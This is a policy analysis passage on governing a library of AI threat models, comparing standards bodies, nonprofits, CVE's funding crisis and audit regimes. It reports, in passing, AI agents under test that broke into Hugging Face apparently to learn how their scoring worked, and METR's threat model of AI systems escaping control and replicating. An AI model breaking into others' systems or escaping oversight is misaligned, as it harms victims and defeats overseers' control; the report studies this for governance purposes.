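The Publicly Available Specification looks promising for a library. A committee can use one to adopt a document that another organisation has published, and the chair alone can start the vote. ISO and IEC also permit competing specifications on the same subject, which would suit a library with rival entries for the same threat.

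The database format is even closer to what a library needs, since members can change one item without reopening the rest. But each change must go through its own procedure. By default, the managers take up to four weeks to prepare a request, members comment for eight weeks, the managers spend up to four more revising it, countries vote for six, and publication takes two. That makes 24 weeks, and reporting the vote can add another four. A committee could shorten some of these periods, but on the default schedule, changing one number in the water-utility entry would take about six months.

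### What consensus buys

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group concerned. This doesn't require unanimity or give anyone a veto, but committees must respond to every comment. If Kenya's standards body objected that the library's entry on water utilities assumed they had spare pumps, the committee would have to respond to the objection.

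National bodies can also appeal within eight weeks of a decision, including on grounds of safety, health or the environment. An appeal can go up through three levels while work on the draft continues. A developer or a water customer cannot appeal directly and would have to persuade a national body to do so. Anyone affected by a workshop agreement, however, can appeal it.

Stability is valuable too. Every standard has a date before which its committee expects not to change it, up to five years away for a first edition. A developer that spends three months building a simulated water utility wants some assurance that the entry won't change before it finishes the test.

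Standards bodies' work also has legal recognition. World Trade Organization rules give international standards a special status, and European countries withdraw national standards that conflict with a new European one. A nonprofit's library would have no such recognition when it launched.

A consensus process can still be closed to outsiders. ISO and IEC bar journalists from meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on one another's positions, so an outsider would have trouble learning which company had asked for a weaker baseline. Europe has a similar problem. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how the standards organisations write the bloc's AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

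### How late standards delayed the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards to specify what companies must do about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the emergency measures that followed. In September 2025 the organisations' technical boards postponed any new AI proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the public enquiry on the requested standards ended, so a European proposal for a threat-model library would have had to wait. In October the boards allowed drafts that passed the enquiry to skip the formal vote, and asked for small groups of experts to finish the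 work. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several members of the AI committee warned that this could undermine consensus.

The EU then delayed the law's main duties for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the duties due in August 2026 will now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months late, and those due in August 2027 will start on 2 August 2028, twelve months late. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the delay would ensure that standards and guidelines were ready before the rules applied. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* adds that technology companies had been lobbying for easier rules, so the missing standards may not have been the only reason. Raposo (2026), a critic who thinks the Act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen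 Problem* that the EU merely gave itself more time.

These standards cover much more than a library entry would, so the delay is only a rough guide to how long an entry would take. But it does show a risk in making laws depend on documents that take a long time to write. If a regulator required developers to test against an entry that was still in committee, a company could postpone the tests just by prolonging the committee's debate.

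### How quickly an entry goes stale

A standard can also be published on time but cover the wrong technology. Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing AI risk standards, two of which date from 2023, mainly address AI systems built for narrow tasks. They contrast these with technical guidance from the Frontier Model Forum and UK AISI, which is easier to update.

An entry's staleness is how much the relevant AI capability has grown since the custodian last revised the entry. If the capability doubles every T months and the custodian revises the entry every R months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(R/T) between revisions.

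The doubling time of METR's time horizon gives a rough value for T. The time horizon is the length of the longest tasks an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. In May 2026, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using an 80% success rate. Four months is therefore a reasonable central value, with three and seven as alternatives.

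| Revision cycle | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 4,096 | 512 | 35 |
| 18 months | 64 | 23 | 5.9 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 month | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

These figures don't include the delay before publication. A draft that passes the ISO enquiry unchanged goes through twelve weeks of voting and up to six of publishing, so it is about 18 weeks old when it appears. If the capability doubles every four months, it has doubled before anyone can use the entry.

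The estimates of T have serious limits. METR's tasks are mostly software work, which resembles only some stages of an attack on a water utility. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that range by May 2026. The figure of 512 depends on the trend continuing for another nine doublings, and nobody can be confident that it will.

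#### Why growth is not the same as error

A 512-fold increase in task length would not make the water-utility entry wrong by a factor of 512. The chance of success cannot exceed 100%, an agent that can work for longer may still fail because it doesn't understand pumps, and defenders also get better tools.

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success double each time the task length doubles. The agent starts with a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. Its true chance would be about 34% after one month, 55% after six months, 91% after 18 months, and more than 99% after 36 months. Cutting a three-year cycle to six months or less would therefore make a real difference, but halving it would achieve little, because the entry would already be badly wrong after 18 months.

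Most of the entry would age far more slowly than this number. The judgements below are estimates.

| Field | How quickly it ages | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance at the stage it eases | Months | A more capable model, or better safeguards |
| Baseline without the new agent | Months to a year | Cheaper criminal services; open-weight models, if the baseline counts them |
| Evidence | Months | New tests and incident reports |
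| Actor's skill and money | Years | A change in who attacks utilities |
| Damage | Years | New equipment, or staff who lose the skill to run a plant by hand |
| Goal and broad stages | Hardly at all | A new kind of extortion, or a new route to the same harm |

ISO's procedure would work well enough for the last three rows. It is much too slow for the agent's chance of success and the baseline, the two numbers that determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

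### How often comparable documents change

IAPS's *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* recommends building databases of attackers' techniques for frontier AI and gives two MITRE catalogues, ATT&CK and ATLAS, as examples. MITRE usually updates ATT&CK twice a year, in spring and autumn. ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems, has no regular schedule but went through several versions in 2025. Anything that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of about 2.8 between twice-yearly updates.

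Maintaining ATT&CK is easier than maintaining the library would be, though, because MITRE can wait for evidence from real incidents. The library's maintainers would also have to anticipate attacks that a new model makes possible.

Developers revise their own safety frameworks less regularly. Google DeepMind published its first three versions in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. OpenAI replaced its first version, published in December 2023, after sixteen months, and Anthropic replaced its May 2025 policy after nine months. Each company could make these changes without an outside vote, which helps explain the speed.

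Of the standards bodies' procedures, only ISO's database one comes close to ATT&CK's pace.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how quickly each kind of custodian could have responded. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage give the main dates:

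- 11 to 13 July: the attack took place.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed it.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.
- 26 August: OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports.

A custodian writing an entry on 17 July could have described the target, but would probably have had to leave the actor field blank. From 20 July, someone with access to OpenAI's findings could have filled it in, with a warning that the attribution was only probable. The goal was still unclear. METR's report concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, a very unusual motive for a break-in. That conclusion became public 46 days after the attack began.

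The table estimates when each custodian could have issued an entry, assuming that it already existed and had competent staff.

| Custodian | Provisional entry | Fuller entry | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | Late July, for members | September | OpenAI, a member, held most of the evidence |
| Government institute | Late July, for vetted readers | September, if ministers allowed publication | The US centre had stopped publishing in June |
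| Independent nonprofit | Late July, from public statements | September | It would need OpenAI's cooperation to learn more |
| Standards body with a working database | None under the default procedure | February or March 2027 | Comment and voting periods |
| Standards body starting a new standard | None | May 2028 to November 2029 | The full procedure |

The dates for the standards body assume that somebody submitted a request on 26 August. If another organisation had published a good entry in early September, a committee chair could have started an eight-week vote to adopt it as a Publicly Available Specification, and the vote would have ended in early November. A standards body could have endorsed someone else's entry much faster than it could have written its own.

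The incident also suggests that faster revision has limited value. A custodian that revised its entries every week could have added little about the agents' goal between late July and mid-August, unless the investigators shared their findings early. For incidents like this one, good access to the investigation could save more time than a shorter revision cycle.

### Keeping results comparable

Fast revision could make developers' results harder to compare. If the custodian changed the water-utility entry every month, OpenAI might test against version 1.3 and Google DeepMind against version 1.7. This is a good objection, but mostly to careless revision.

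Version numbers could indicate the kind of change made. If version 1.4 raised the baseline from 10% to 20% but kept the same stages, nobody would need to repeat a test, because anyone with the old results could compare them with the new baseline. If version 2.0 added a stage, developers would need a new test. The custodian could limit changes that require new tests to twice a year, and test a few older models against both versions to show how much the revision changed the results.

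Urgent threats could go into provisional entries with an expiry date. ISO and IEC already do this by withdrawing Publicly Available Specifications after six years unless a committee converts them into another type of document. A library might allow 90 days. An entry on the Hugging Face incident, issued on 21 July, would have expired on 19 October, almost eight weeks after the independent reports came out. That would have been enough time to confirm, correct or withdraw it. But an entry shouldn't disappear merely because the staff were busy, so an expired one should stay visible, clearly labelled as unreviewed.

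Provisional entries should also have less influence than confirmed ones. A developer could use a provisional entry to look for a problem, but a regulator shouldn't block a model based on a guess about an attacker that someone made three days ago.

The custodian could also separate the format of an entry from its content. A formal standard could specify which fields every entry needs, how to express a baseline, what a version number means and how to label an omission. These rules don't depend on what the latest model can do, so a two- or three-year procedure would be acceptable. The numbers and evidence could change as often as necessary.

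ISO's rules allow it to appoint a maintenance agency with delegated authority to update standards that need frequent changes. The agency for ISO's country codes updated Swaziland's entry to Eswatini in 2018 without waiting for a new edition of the standard. Writing a threat model takes far more judgement than updating a country's name, so an agency for the library would need stricter rules on evidence and appeals.

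People would sometimes disagree about whether a change was to the format or the content. For example, if utilities began to use their own AI agents for defence, someone might want a new field to describe them. Under ISO's database rules, changing the structure takes a longer procedure than changing an item. The library's custodian could put the information in the evidence field straight away and add a proper field at the next revision of the standard.

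## Independent nonprofits and secure funding

An independent nonprofit can revise an entry as soon as its staff agree on the change, and it doesn't sell AI models or answer to a minister. But it needs money, and its funders may be able to stop the work. The best evidence of this risk is CVE, a list of software flaws that a nonprofit has run since 1999 and that came within about a day of stopping in April 2025.

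### Four kinds of independence

Keeping developers off a nonprofit's board doesn't make it fully independent of them. A developer could still stop funding it, refuse to let it test AI models, or hire its best people.

| | What makes a nonprofit dependent | What could happen to the water-utility entry |
|---|---|---|
| Money | One funder pays most of the bills | Staff avoid an attacker that the funder would rather not discuss |
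| Board | The assessed firms, or a minister, choose its members | The board keeps postponing a stricter baseline |
| Access to AI models | A developer lends its models and can take them back | The estimate relies on last year's agent, or testers soften a finding to keep their access |
| Staff | People come from the developers or hope to work there next | An author gives a former employer the benefit of the doubt |

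A nonprofit can be independent in some ways but not others. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs CVE, sells no software and has its own board of trustees, but it relies on the US government for its income.

Staff ties to developers are the hardest to deal with, because the people who know most about testing AI models have often worked for the companies that make them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano of the US centre, who founded the research group where METR began. A ban on hiring from developers would leave a custodian with few competent candidates. The custodian could instead publish where its staff used to work, require staff to sell any shares in AI companies, and have authors wait a year before joining a company that their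 entries affect. The rule on shares may matter most, since a former employee's stock could be worth far more than a nonprofit salary.

### How CVE works

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a list that gives each security flaw a single number. When a severe flaw turned up in the widely used Log4j software in 2021, everyone could refer to it as CVE-2021-44228. *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025) illustrates the need for such a list with an example from the 1999 paper that introduced CVE. A flaw discovered in 1991 let intruders reach files on a network by guessing. One security product later labelled it "nfs-guess," another called it "NFS file handle guessing check," and an official warning filed it under the name of some software patches. Anyone comparing the three had to read the descriptions to work out that they meant the same flaw.

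MITRE grew out of a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958 and now runs research centres for the US government. One of those centres operates CVE. The government has always funded CVE, currently through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

Organisations other than MITRE write most of the records. More than 450 organisations have authority to issue CVE numbers, mostly software makers but also open-source projects, emergency response teams and security researchers. Typically, a researcher reports a flaw to the software's maker, which assigns a number and publishes a short record. Security tools then compare the records with the software an organisation uses and warn about anything that needs fixing. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reports that contributors added nearly 23,500 records in six months of 2025, and that American taxpayers paid for fewer than a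 tenth of them.

CVE already separates authors from a custodian, much as a threat-model library would. Hundreds of authors write its entries, mostly at their own expense, and one central body keeps the list and its rules.

### The contract that nearly ran out

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE list of security flaws was about to expire. In a letter quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a MITRE vice president predicted damage to national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. Existing entries would stay online, but nobody would add new ones after 16 April.

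CISA rescued the programme at the last minute by using an option to extend the contract for 11 months. The whole contract was worth $57.8 million, according to The Record, and it also covered related work, such as a catalogue of common coding errors.

Leiserson and colleagues attribute the near-lapse to administrative delays and blame the programme's design for making those delays so dangerous. CVE had one sponsor and no reserve fund. Its hundreds of volunteer authors couldn't protect it because they all relied on the same central body to publish their work.

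Even a short gap in funding can do lasting damage. In early 2024, a contract lapsed for staff who added details to the National Vulnerability Database, a separate American service that builds on CVE. NIST eventually found more money, but Leiserson and colleagues report that it had still not cleared the resulting backlog by October 2025.

#### Rival lists

Other organisations began to prepare for CVE's failure almost immediately. Several members of its board founded the CVE Foundation, which wanted to move the programme to a nonprofit with international governance and several funders. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system, as The Stack reported. The European Union opened its own database in May 2025, and VulnCheck, a private security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the programme faltered.

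These alternatives made a total collapse less likely, but they risked bringing back the confusion of the 1990s, when one flaw could have several names. The European database avoids most of this problem by building on CVE's numbers. Leiserson and colleagues similarly propose that an international body keep one global catalogue and that governments build their own services on top of it.

In September 2025 CISA objected to handing over the CVE programme, arguing that private bodies have conflicts of interest because a software maker may prefer to hide a flaw that could hurt its reputation. This is a good argument against letting software companies run CVE, but a weaker one against the CVE Foundation, which proposed a charity. A charity that took most of its money from software companies would still have the same problem. Board members who spoke anonymously to The Record replied that the US government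 was only one of 470 contributors and had never set the programme's strategy.

#### CVE in late 2026

The immediate danger to CVE's funding has passed. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO Online, 2026) cites sources who said CVE now had a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a CVE board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said the programme had previously competed for leftover money. The foundation is now reconsidering its plans.

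But the board still can't see the contract. One member asked for it again in January, and MITRE's staff said they could not provide it, according to the board's minutes (CVE Board, 2026). CSO Online reports that the board has 24 members and mostly gives advice, while MITRE makes the final decisions. People who have given years of unpaid work to the list therefore don't know how much it costs or what MITRE has promised in return for the money.

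Congress may make CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme more permanent. DiMolfetta reported in June that legislators planned to write that role into the 2027 defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make the programme less adaptable (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

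The work is growing quickly, partly because AI models have become good at finding flaws. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) cites a forecast of about 96,000 new records for the year. In September CISA published a plan to improve the records' quality. Its suggested measures include how many conflicts of interest the programme identifies and resolves. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said in Starks's *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026) that CISA could already calculate many of the suggested measures but didn't publish them. CISA was still in charge in November, when O'Flaherty's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) examined what the plan would mean for businesses.

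CVE's funding has become more secure but not more independent. A protected budget line is much better than leftover money, but CISA still pays for everything, and a future administration or Congress could change its mind.

### What a threat-model library can learn from CVE

The lessons about money apply to a threat model library. Its custodian should have more than one funder and enough savings to survive a late contract. It should publish its budget and the terms on which it accepts money. Other organisations should hold complete copies of the public entries, with permission to continue them if the custodian closes. Everyone should agree to keep the same entry numbers so a new custodian wouldn't have to start again.

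CVE is a poor guide to who should have the final say over an entry, because a vulnerability can usually be verified. Engineers who disagree about one can run the software and see whether the attack works, and a working attack is very strong evidence. Companies still sometimes deny that odd behaviour is a flaw, and experts can disagree about how urgent a repair is.

Nobody can run a test to see whether the baseline in the water-utility entry is right, and the entry's severity cut-off is a value judgement. CVE can let software makers publish records about their own products because outsiders can often disprove a false record. Outsiders would have no comparable way to check a baseline that a developer set for its own AI agent.

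A lapse can also make threat models less accurate, whereas a CVE record from 2021 still correctly describes the flaw. After an 11-month gap, the water-utility entry's estimate of the AI agent's chance of success could be badly out of date, and developers might keep using it without noticing. A library that lost its funding should therefore label every entry with the date maintenance stopped.

The library would have perhaps a hundred entries, while CVE adds tens of thousands a year. So it wouldn't need hundreds of authors or automatic approval, and its custodian would have time to examine each disagreement.

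### AI nonprofits that already do some of this work

METR, SecureBio and SaferAI have all produced work that a library could use. The table lists what they have published and the main facts about their funding and ties to developers.

| Nonprofit | Relevant work | Main funding | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | A threat model of AI systems that copy themselves; comparisons of safety policies; measurements of AI agents' abilities | Donations, including about $17 million promised through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, in 2024 | Takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, but has used free model access and computing credits |
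| SecureBio | A virology test of 322 questions | Grants from foundations and the AI Safety Fund | Four developers help to pay for the AI Safety Fund |
| SaferAI | Scores for twelve safety frameworks; nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks | Apparently philanthropic grants for the most part | Helped G42 write a framework that it later scored |

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) is already close to a library entry. The attacker is an AI system outside human control that earns money, buys computing power and uses it to run more copies of itself. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale once AI models became capable enough. The conclusion is contestable, but the paper separates the steps, so critics can say which one they doubt.

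SecureBio mostly supplies evidence rather than complete threat models. In its 2025 virology test, expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. These results would be useful in an entry on biological weapons, although the test measures knowledge and is only weak evidence of whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

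SaferAI has the closest thing to a small collection of risk models. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides attacks into steps using MITRE's ATT&CK, uses expert judgments of how much AI would help at each step, and combines those judgments into an estimate of the harm. Part of the method uses AI models to imitate experts, which saves money but could build the models' mistakes into the results.

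SaferAI also shows its reasoning well. For each of the 780 scores in its study of safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues give the relevant quotation, an explanation and a suggestion for improvement. A custodian could do the same for every contested field in an entry, so that readers could spot a weak argument even if they couldn't check the author's motives.

The three nonprofits' rules about money address different problems. METR refuses payment for evaluations, which makes it harder for a developer to buy a good result, but free access and computing credits are still valuable. A pooled fund like the one that supported SecureBio puts some distance between a company and the author, though less now that the Frontier Model Forum manages the fund. SaferAI's work for G42 would be a conflict of interest for a custodian even if G42 had paid nothing, because the staff would be judging their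 own advice.

All three would make good authors. A custodian would need stricter rules, since it would decide between rival authors.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI labs and said Anthropic would do so regardless of what its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment.

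Embedded evaluators could give a library much better evidence than occasional tests would. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that interpreting a test correctly can require knowing in detail how it was developed, and that some methods involve repeated work on one model. Evaluators could do this work on the company's own servers, so the company would not have to send valuable models elsewhere. For the water-utility entry, an evaluator might see hundreds of failed and successful attempts instead of a one-page summary of the best result.

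A company can, however, withdraw its invitation to nonprofit evaluators. It could also keep them but show them only some models, give them too little time, or use a confidentiality agreement to stop them from publishing. Evaluators who want to stay may become cautious without any threat from the company. Even UK AISI, with a government behind it, found that developers could withhold their newest models, and a nonprofit has much less bargaining power.

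Access on imperfect terms can still be useful. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face produced the best public explanation of the AI agents' motives, and it could hardly have done so without OpenAI's cooperation. But a voluntary arrangement is most likely to fail when the company has something embarrassing to hide, which is when outsiders most need access.

A better agreement could last two years, require six months' notice to end it, and let the evaluators announce that they had lost access or had never seen a particular model. A company could also put the promise in its published safety framework. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for violating such a framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The fine would be small for these companies, but an official finding that one had broken its promise might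 do more damage.

Governments could go further and require developers to give access to named outside evaluators, an option Thurnherr and colleagues mention. Either way, the library custodian's staff should not also serve as embedded evaluators. Someone who shares an office with a developer's engineers can supply excellent evidence, but shouldn't decide whether that developer's model crosses a threshold.

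### Four ways to pay

A custodian that needed $3 million a year, about what the Frontier Model Forum took in during its 2025 financial year, could raise the money in several ways.

| Source | How it could raise $3 million | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | Spend 4% a year of a $75 million fund | Nobody can threaten next year's budget | Hard to raise, and hard to correct a bad custodian |
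| Levy | Charge every frontier developer a compulsory fee | A developer can't punish an entry by withholding money | Needs a law, and politicians could change the fee |
| Several governments | Collect $600,000 from each of five | No single government can stop the work by itself | Late budgets and diplomatic disputes |
| Pooled philanthropy | Several donors pay into one fund | Quick to start, with no law needed | Donors' interests change, and the fund's manager may close |

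The endowment gives the strongest protection, but $75 million is more than six times the size of the AI Safety Fund. Developers could easily afford it. If they paid in their own shares, however, the custodian's budget would depend on the share prices of the companies it was assessing, so the custodian should sell any shares immediately. An endowment would also leave a careless or biased custodian with enough money to ignore its critics. Fixed terms for board members and a public review every few years would reduce that risk.

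A levy has a good precedent in accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board is a private nonprofit that writes the rules for American companies' accounts. It used to depend partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies, including some with a strong interest in the rules. After the Enron scandal, a 2002 law replaced those contributions with compulsory fees on listed companies, so a company that hates a new rule still has to pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the board's budget, which gives the government some power over it, and companies can still lobby Congress.

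A custodian with several funders is much less likely to lose its whole budget at once. Suppose a custodian with one funder has a 10% chance each year of losing that funder, and with it the whole budget. If it instead has five equal funders, each with the same 10% chance of leaving and each deciding independently, the chance of losing more than half the budget in a year is below 1%. The chance that at least one funder leaves is 41%, however, so the custodian would often have to replace some of its income. A large loss would also be more likely if a recession or a political dispute affected several funders together.

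A reserve would cover most of these smaller losses. Enough to run the programme for eighteen months would cost $4.5 million, far less than an endowment, and would last longer than CVE's emergency extension.

Leiserson and colleagues want governments, philanthropies and industry to contribute to a successor to CVE. A library of threat models would probably have to start with philanthropy, because donors can act before any legislature does. A levy on developers would make more sense once regulators or courts began to rely on the entries, because developers would then have a stronger reason to influence the custodian and a clearer duty to fund it.

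### Would a nonprofit just answer to its donors?

Critics of this model can point out that nobody elected the donors. A foundation that cares mostly about human extinction might pay for entries on engineered pandemics and ignore AI systems that discriminate against job applicants. It could do this by funding nonprofits that already agreed with it, without giving them orders. Donors can also have financial interests in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, both invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

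Supporters can reply that every custodian depends on someone for money. A consortium needs its members' fees, and a government institute needs a budget. Most donors have no AI model waiting for approval, and a nonprofit can limit their influence more easily than a consortium can limit the influence of companies on its board. The nonprofit could refuse to take more than a fifth of its income from one donor, accept only grants that last several years and support its general work, and publish every funding agreement. Donors with shares in a developer could disclose them and take no part in choosing the nonprofit's board.

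These rules would work fairly well against a donor who wanted to change the baseline in the water-utility entry. They would do much less about donors who all had the same view of which threats matter, since five such foundations are hardly more diverse than one. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that publicly accountable bodies should play a larger part in developing evaluations when companies and outside groups both have conflicting incentives. The same reasoning applies to the choice of threats. A nonprofit could keep its freedom to revise the evidence while a more representative body decided which harms the library must cover, so donors would fund the work without choosing the list.

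## Arrangements that divide the work among several bodies

Each kind of custodian does some of the library's eight jobs well and others badly, so dividing the jobs could let each body do what it does best. The danger is that if an entry turns out to be badly wrong, nobody has to answer for it.

### Which jobs to separate

Proposing entries and supplying evidence are easy to delegate, because somebody else later decides what to accept. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a blog post, argues that producing facts and judging them take very different skills, so one organisation gains little by doing both. The author suspects that third parties should produce only a small share of the relevant facts and that companies should report the rest. If that's right, a library needs people who are good at questioning a company's evidence more than people who can produce their own.

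Setting parameters is harder to share. If two bodies must both agree to change the baseline in the water-utility entry, each can delay the change and blame the other. If each independently approves 80% of sound corrections within a month, only 64% would get both approvals in that time. Giving each field one owner is safer. The owner can consult anyone but makes and signs the final decision.

Separate bodies can handle restriction and revision only if they keep each other informed. A government that withholds a detail from the public version has to tell that version's editor when the detail changes, or the two versions will gradually come to describe different threats.

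### Lessons from nine audit regimes

*Public vs Private Bodies* is the most useful comparison of how industries divide this kind of work, although it covers audits and contains little about threat models. Stein and colleagues studied eight American regimes and one European one, rating each on up to seven factors, such as how uncertain the risks are, how much harm outsiders could suffer, and how few companies dominate the market. The table averages those ratings, where 1 is low and 3 is high.

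| Industry | What the auditors check | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Cybersecurity | 2.66 |
| Aviation | Whether civil aircraft are fit to fly | 2.43 |
| Life sciences | Medical software | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Compliance with the Digital Services Act | 2.0 |
| Defence contractors | Cybersecurity | 1.86 |
| Power grids | Cybersecurity | 1.86 |
| Finance | Risks of securities | 1.5 |
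| Telecommunications | Radio devices | 1.43 |
| Accounting | Companies' annual reports | 1.43 |
| Advanced AI | Governance, security and the models themselves | 1.7 to 2.86 |

The study splits an audit into three tasks, which are developing the method, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. In nuclear cybersecurity, everyone helps develop the method, public bodies and plant staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

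Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step logic:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. An audit is critical if the risks are severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive, or a company's claims are expensive to verify. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, expertise and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. This matters more when there are many audits to do.
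3. Choose the auditors whose strengths fit the answers.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies run a test themselves when it concerns a critical risk, such as one to national security, requires access to a model's inner workings, and involves sensitive information. Private auditors could audit company governance, carry out most security audits and run simpler tests of models, under public supervision.

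The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The study shows who does the auditing in each industry, but it doesn't measure whether the audits work. Some of its measures are rough, such as using the number of Google News results to gauge public concern. The score for AI ranges from just above finance to higher than nuclear power, so the scores alone don't show how involved governments should be. The staffing estimates also vary widely. For an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, scaling from the medical-device regime gives 100 to 200 public auditors and scaling from nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000, and the paper settles on an estimate in the hundreds.

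Still, the logic helps with a library because it applies to individual pieces of work. Almost any competent body could own the broad stages of the water-utility entry, since they are neither secret nor hard to check. But a public body should own the information about known weaknesses at particular utilities, because it is secret and hard to check.

The division of work can also change over time. In several industries, including aviation and life sciences, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and gradually passed some of the auditing to private firms. A government institute might likewise write the first few entries on a new threat and hand over later ones to another body.

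### Three ways to divide a library

The three arrangements below all use several bodies, but they put the final decision in different places.

| | Draft-and-approve | Split custody | Federated libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Companies, perhaps through a consortium | Outside researchers, with evidence from companies; government specialists write the classified annex | Each library's own authors |
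| Who decides | A public body | A nonprofit for the main entry; a government institute for the annex | Each library for itself |
| Who restricts | The public body, after companies mark what they consider sensitive | The nonprofit for vetted readers; the institute for secrets | Each library |
| Who revises | Companies propose changes and the public body approves them | The nonprofit, with corrections from the institute | Each library, on its own schedule |
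| Who pays | Companies pay for drafting; fees and taxes pay for review | Donors at first and perhaps a levy later; the government pays for the annex | Each library's funders |

#### Draft-and-approve and the EU taskforce

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on general-purpose AI (GPAI) published by the research organisation RAND, proposed a group of vetted, independent researchers within the institutions that the EU's AI Act created. Its role would be close to that of the approving body in a draft-and-approve arrangement. The proposed group is different from the taskforce that the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice later set up.

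The researchers would help keep an up-to-date list of AI's systemic risks, with a precise description of each and examples of experiments that could reveal it. They would publish evaluation standards every twelve months, or sooner after an alert. They would also approve outside evaluators and audit their results. Companies would promise to provide documents such as incident reports, and to give access to their AI models, including versions without safeguards.

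The paper suggests that the group could be part of either the Act's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies, or its advisory forum, which can include people from industry and has a permanent seat for CEN. For a library, the panel would be better suited to approving entries, and the forum to collecting drafts and objections.

Under this proposal, the taskforce would write the standards itself, so companies would not write the first draft. This would give companies less chance to frame a threat in their own favour, but the taskforce would need more staff. Paskov and colleagues expect recruitment to be difficult, since public salaries are lower and conflict-of-interest rules exclude many experts. They also worry that slow procedures could leave the standards out of date, and that having standards at all could make people think the risks were under control.

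#### Split custody

Nobody appears to have proposed splitting custody of AI threat models between a nonprofit and a government, but people have tried each half of that arrangement separately. The nonprofit IBBIS decides who may read hazardous research on DNA screening, and the US nuclear security agency turned secret knowledge into a list of warning signs that Anthropic could use. Neither case shows what happens when the nonprofit and the government disagree about an entry.

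#### Federated libraries and the Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting accidents and near misses with AI agents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) counts more than 120 organisations in the alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Members would have to report an AI system that broke into someone else's computers, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission.

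The draft sets deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe:

- 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data
- four business days to send SAFE a confidential first report
- 30 days to publish a preliminary account, where security and legal limits allow
- 90 days to report on repairs

According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), people from across the AI field would govern SAFE independently, and no single vendor or part of the industry would control its findings. SAFE would focus on learning, leave blame and enforcement to others, and treat open and proprietary systems alike. It could also publish a shared catalogue of tests, detection rules and other defences. The catalogue would cover remedies rather than threats, but it and a threat model library could refer to each other.

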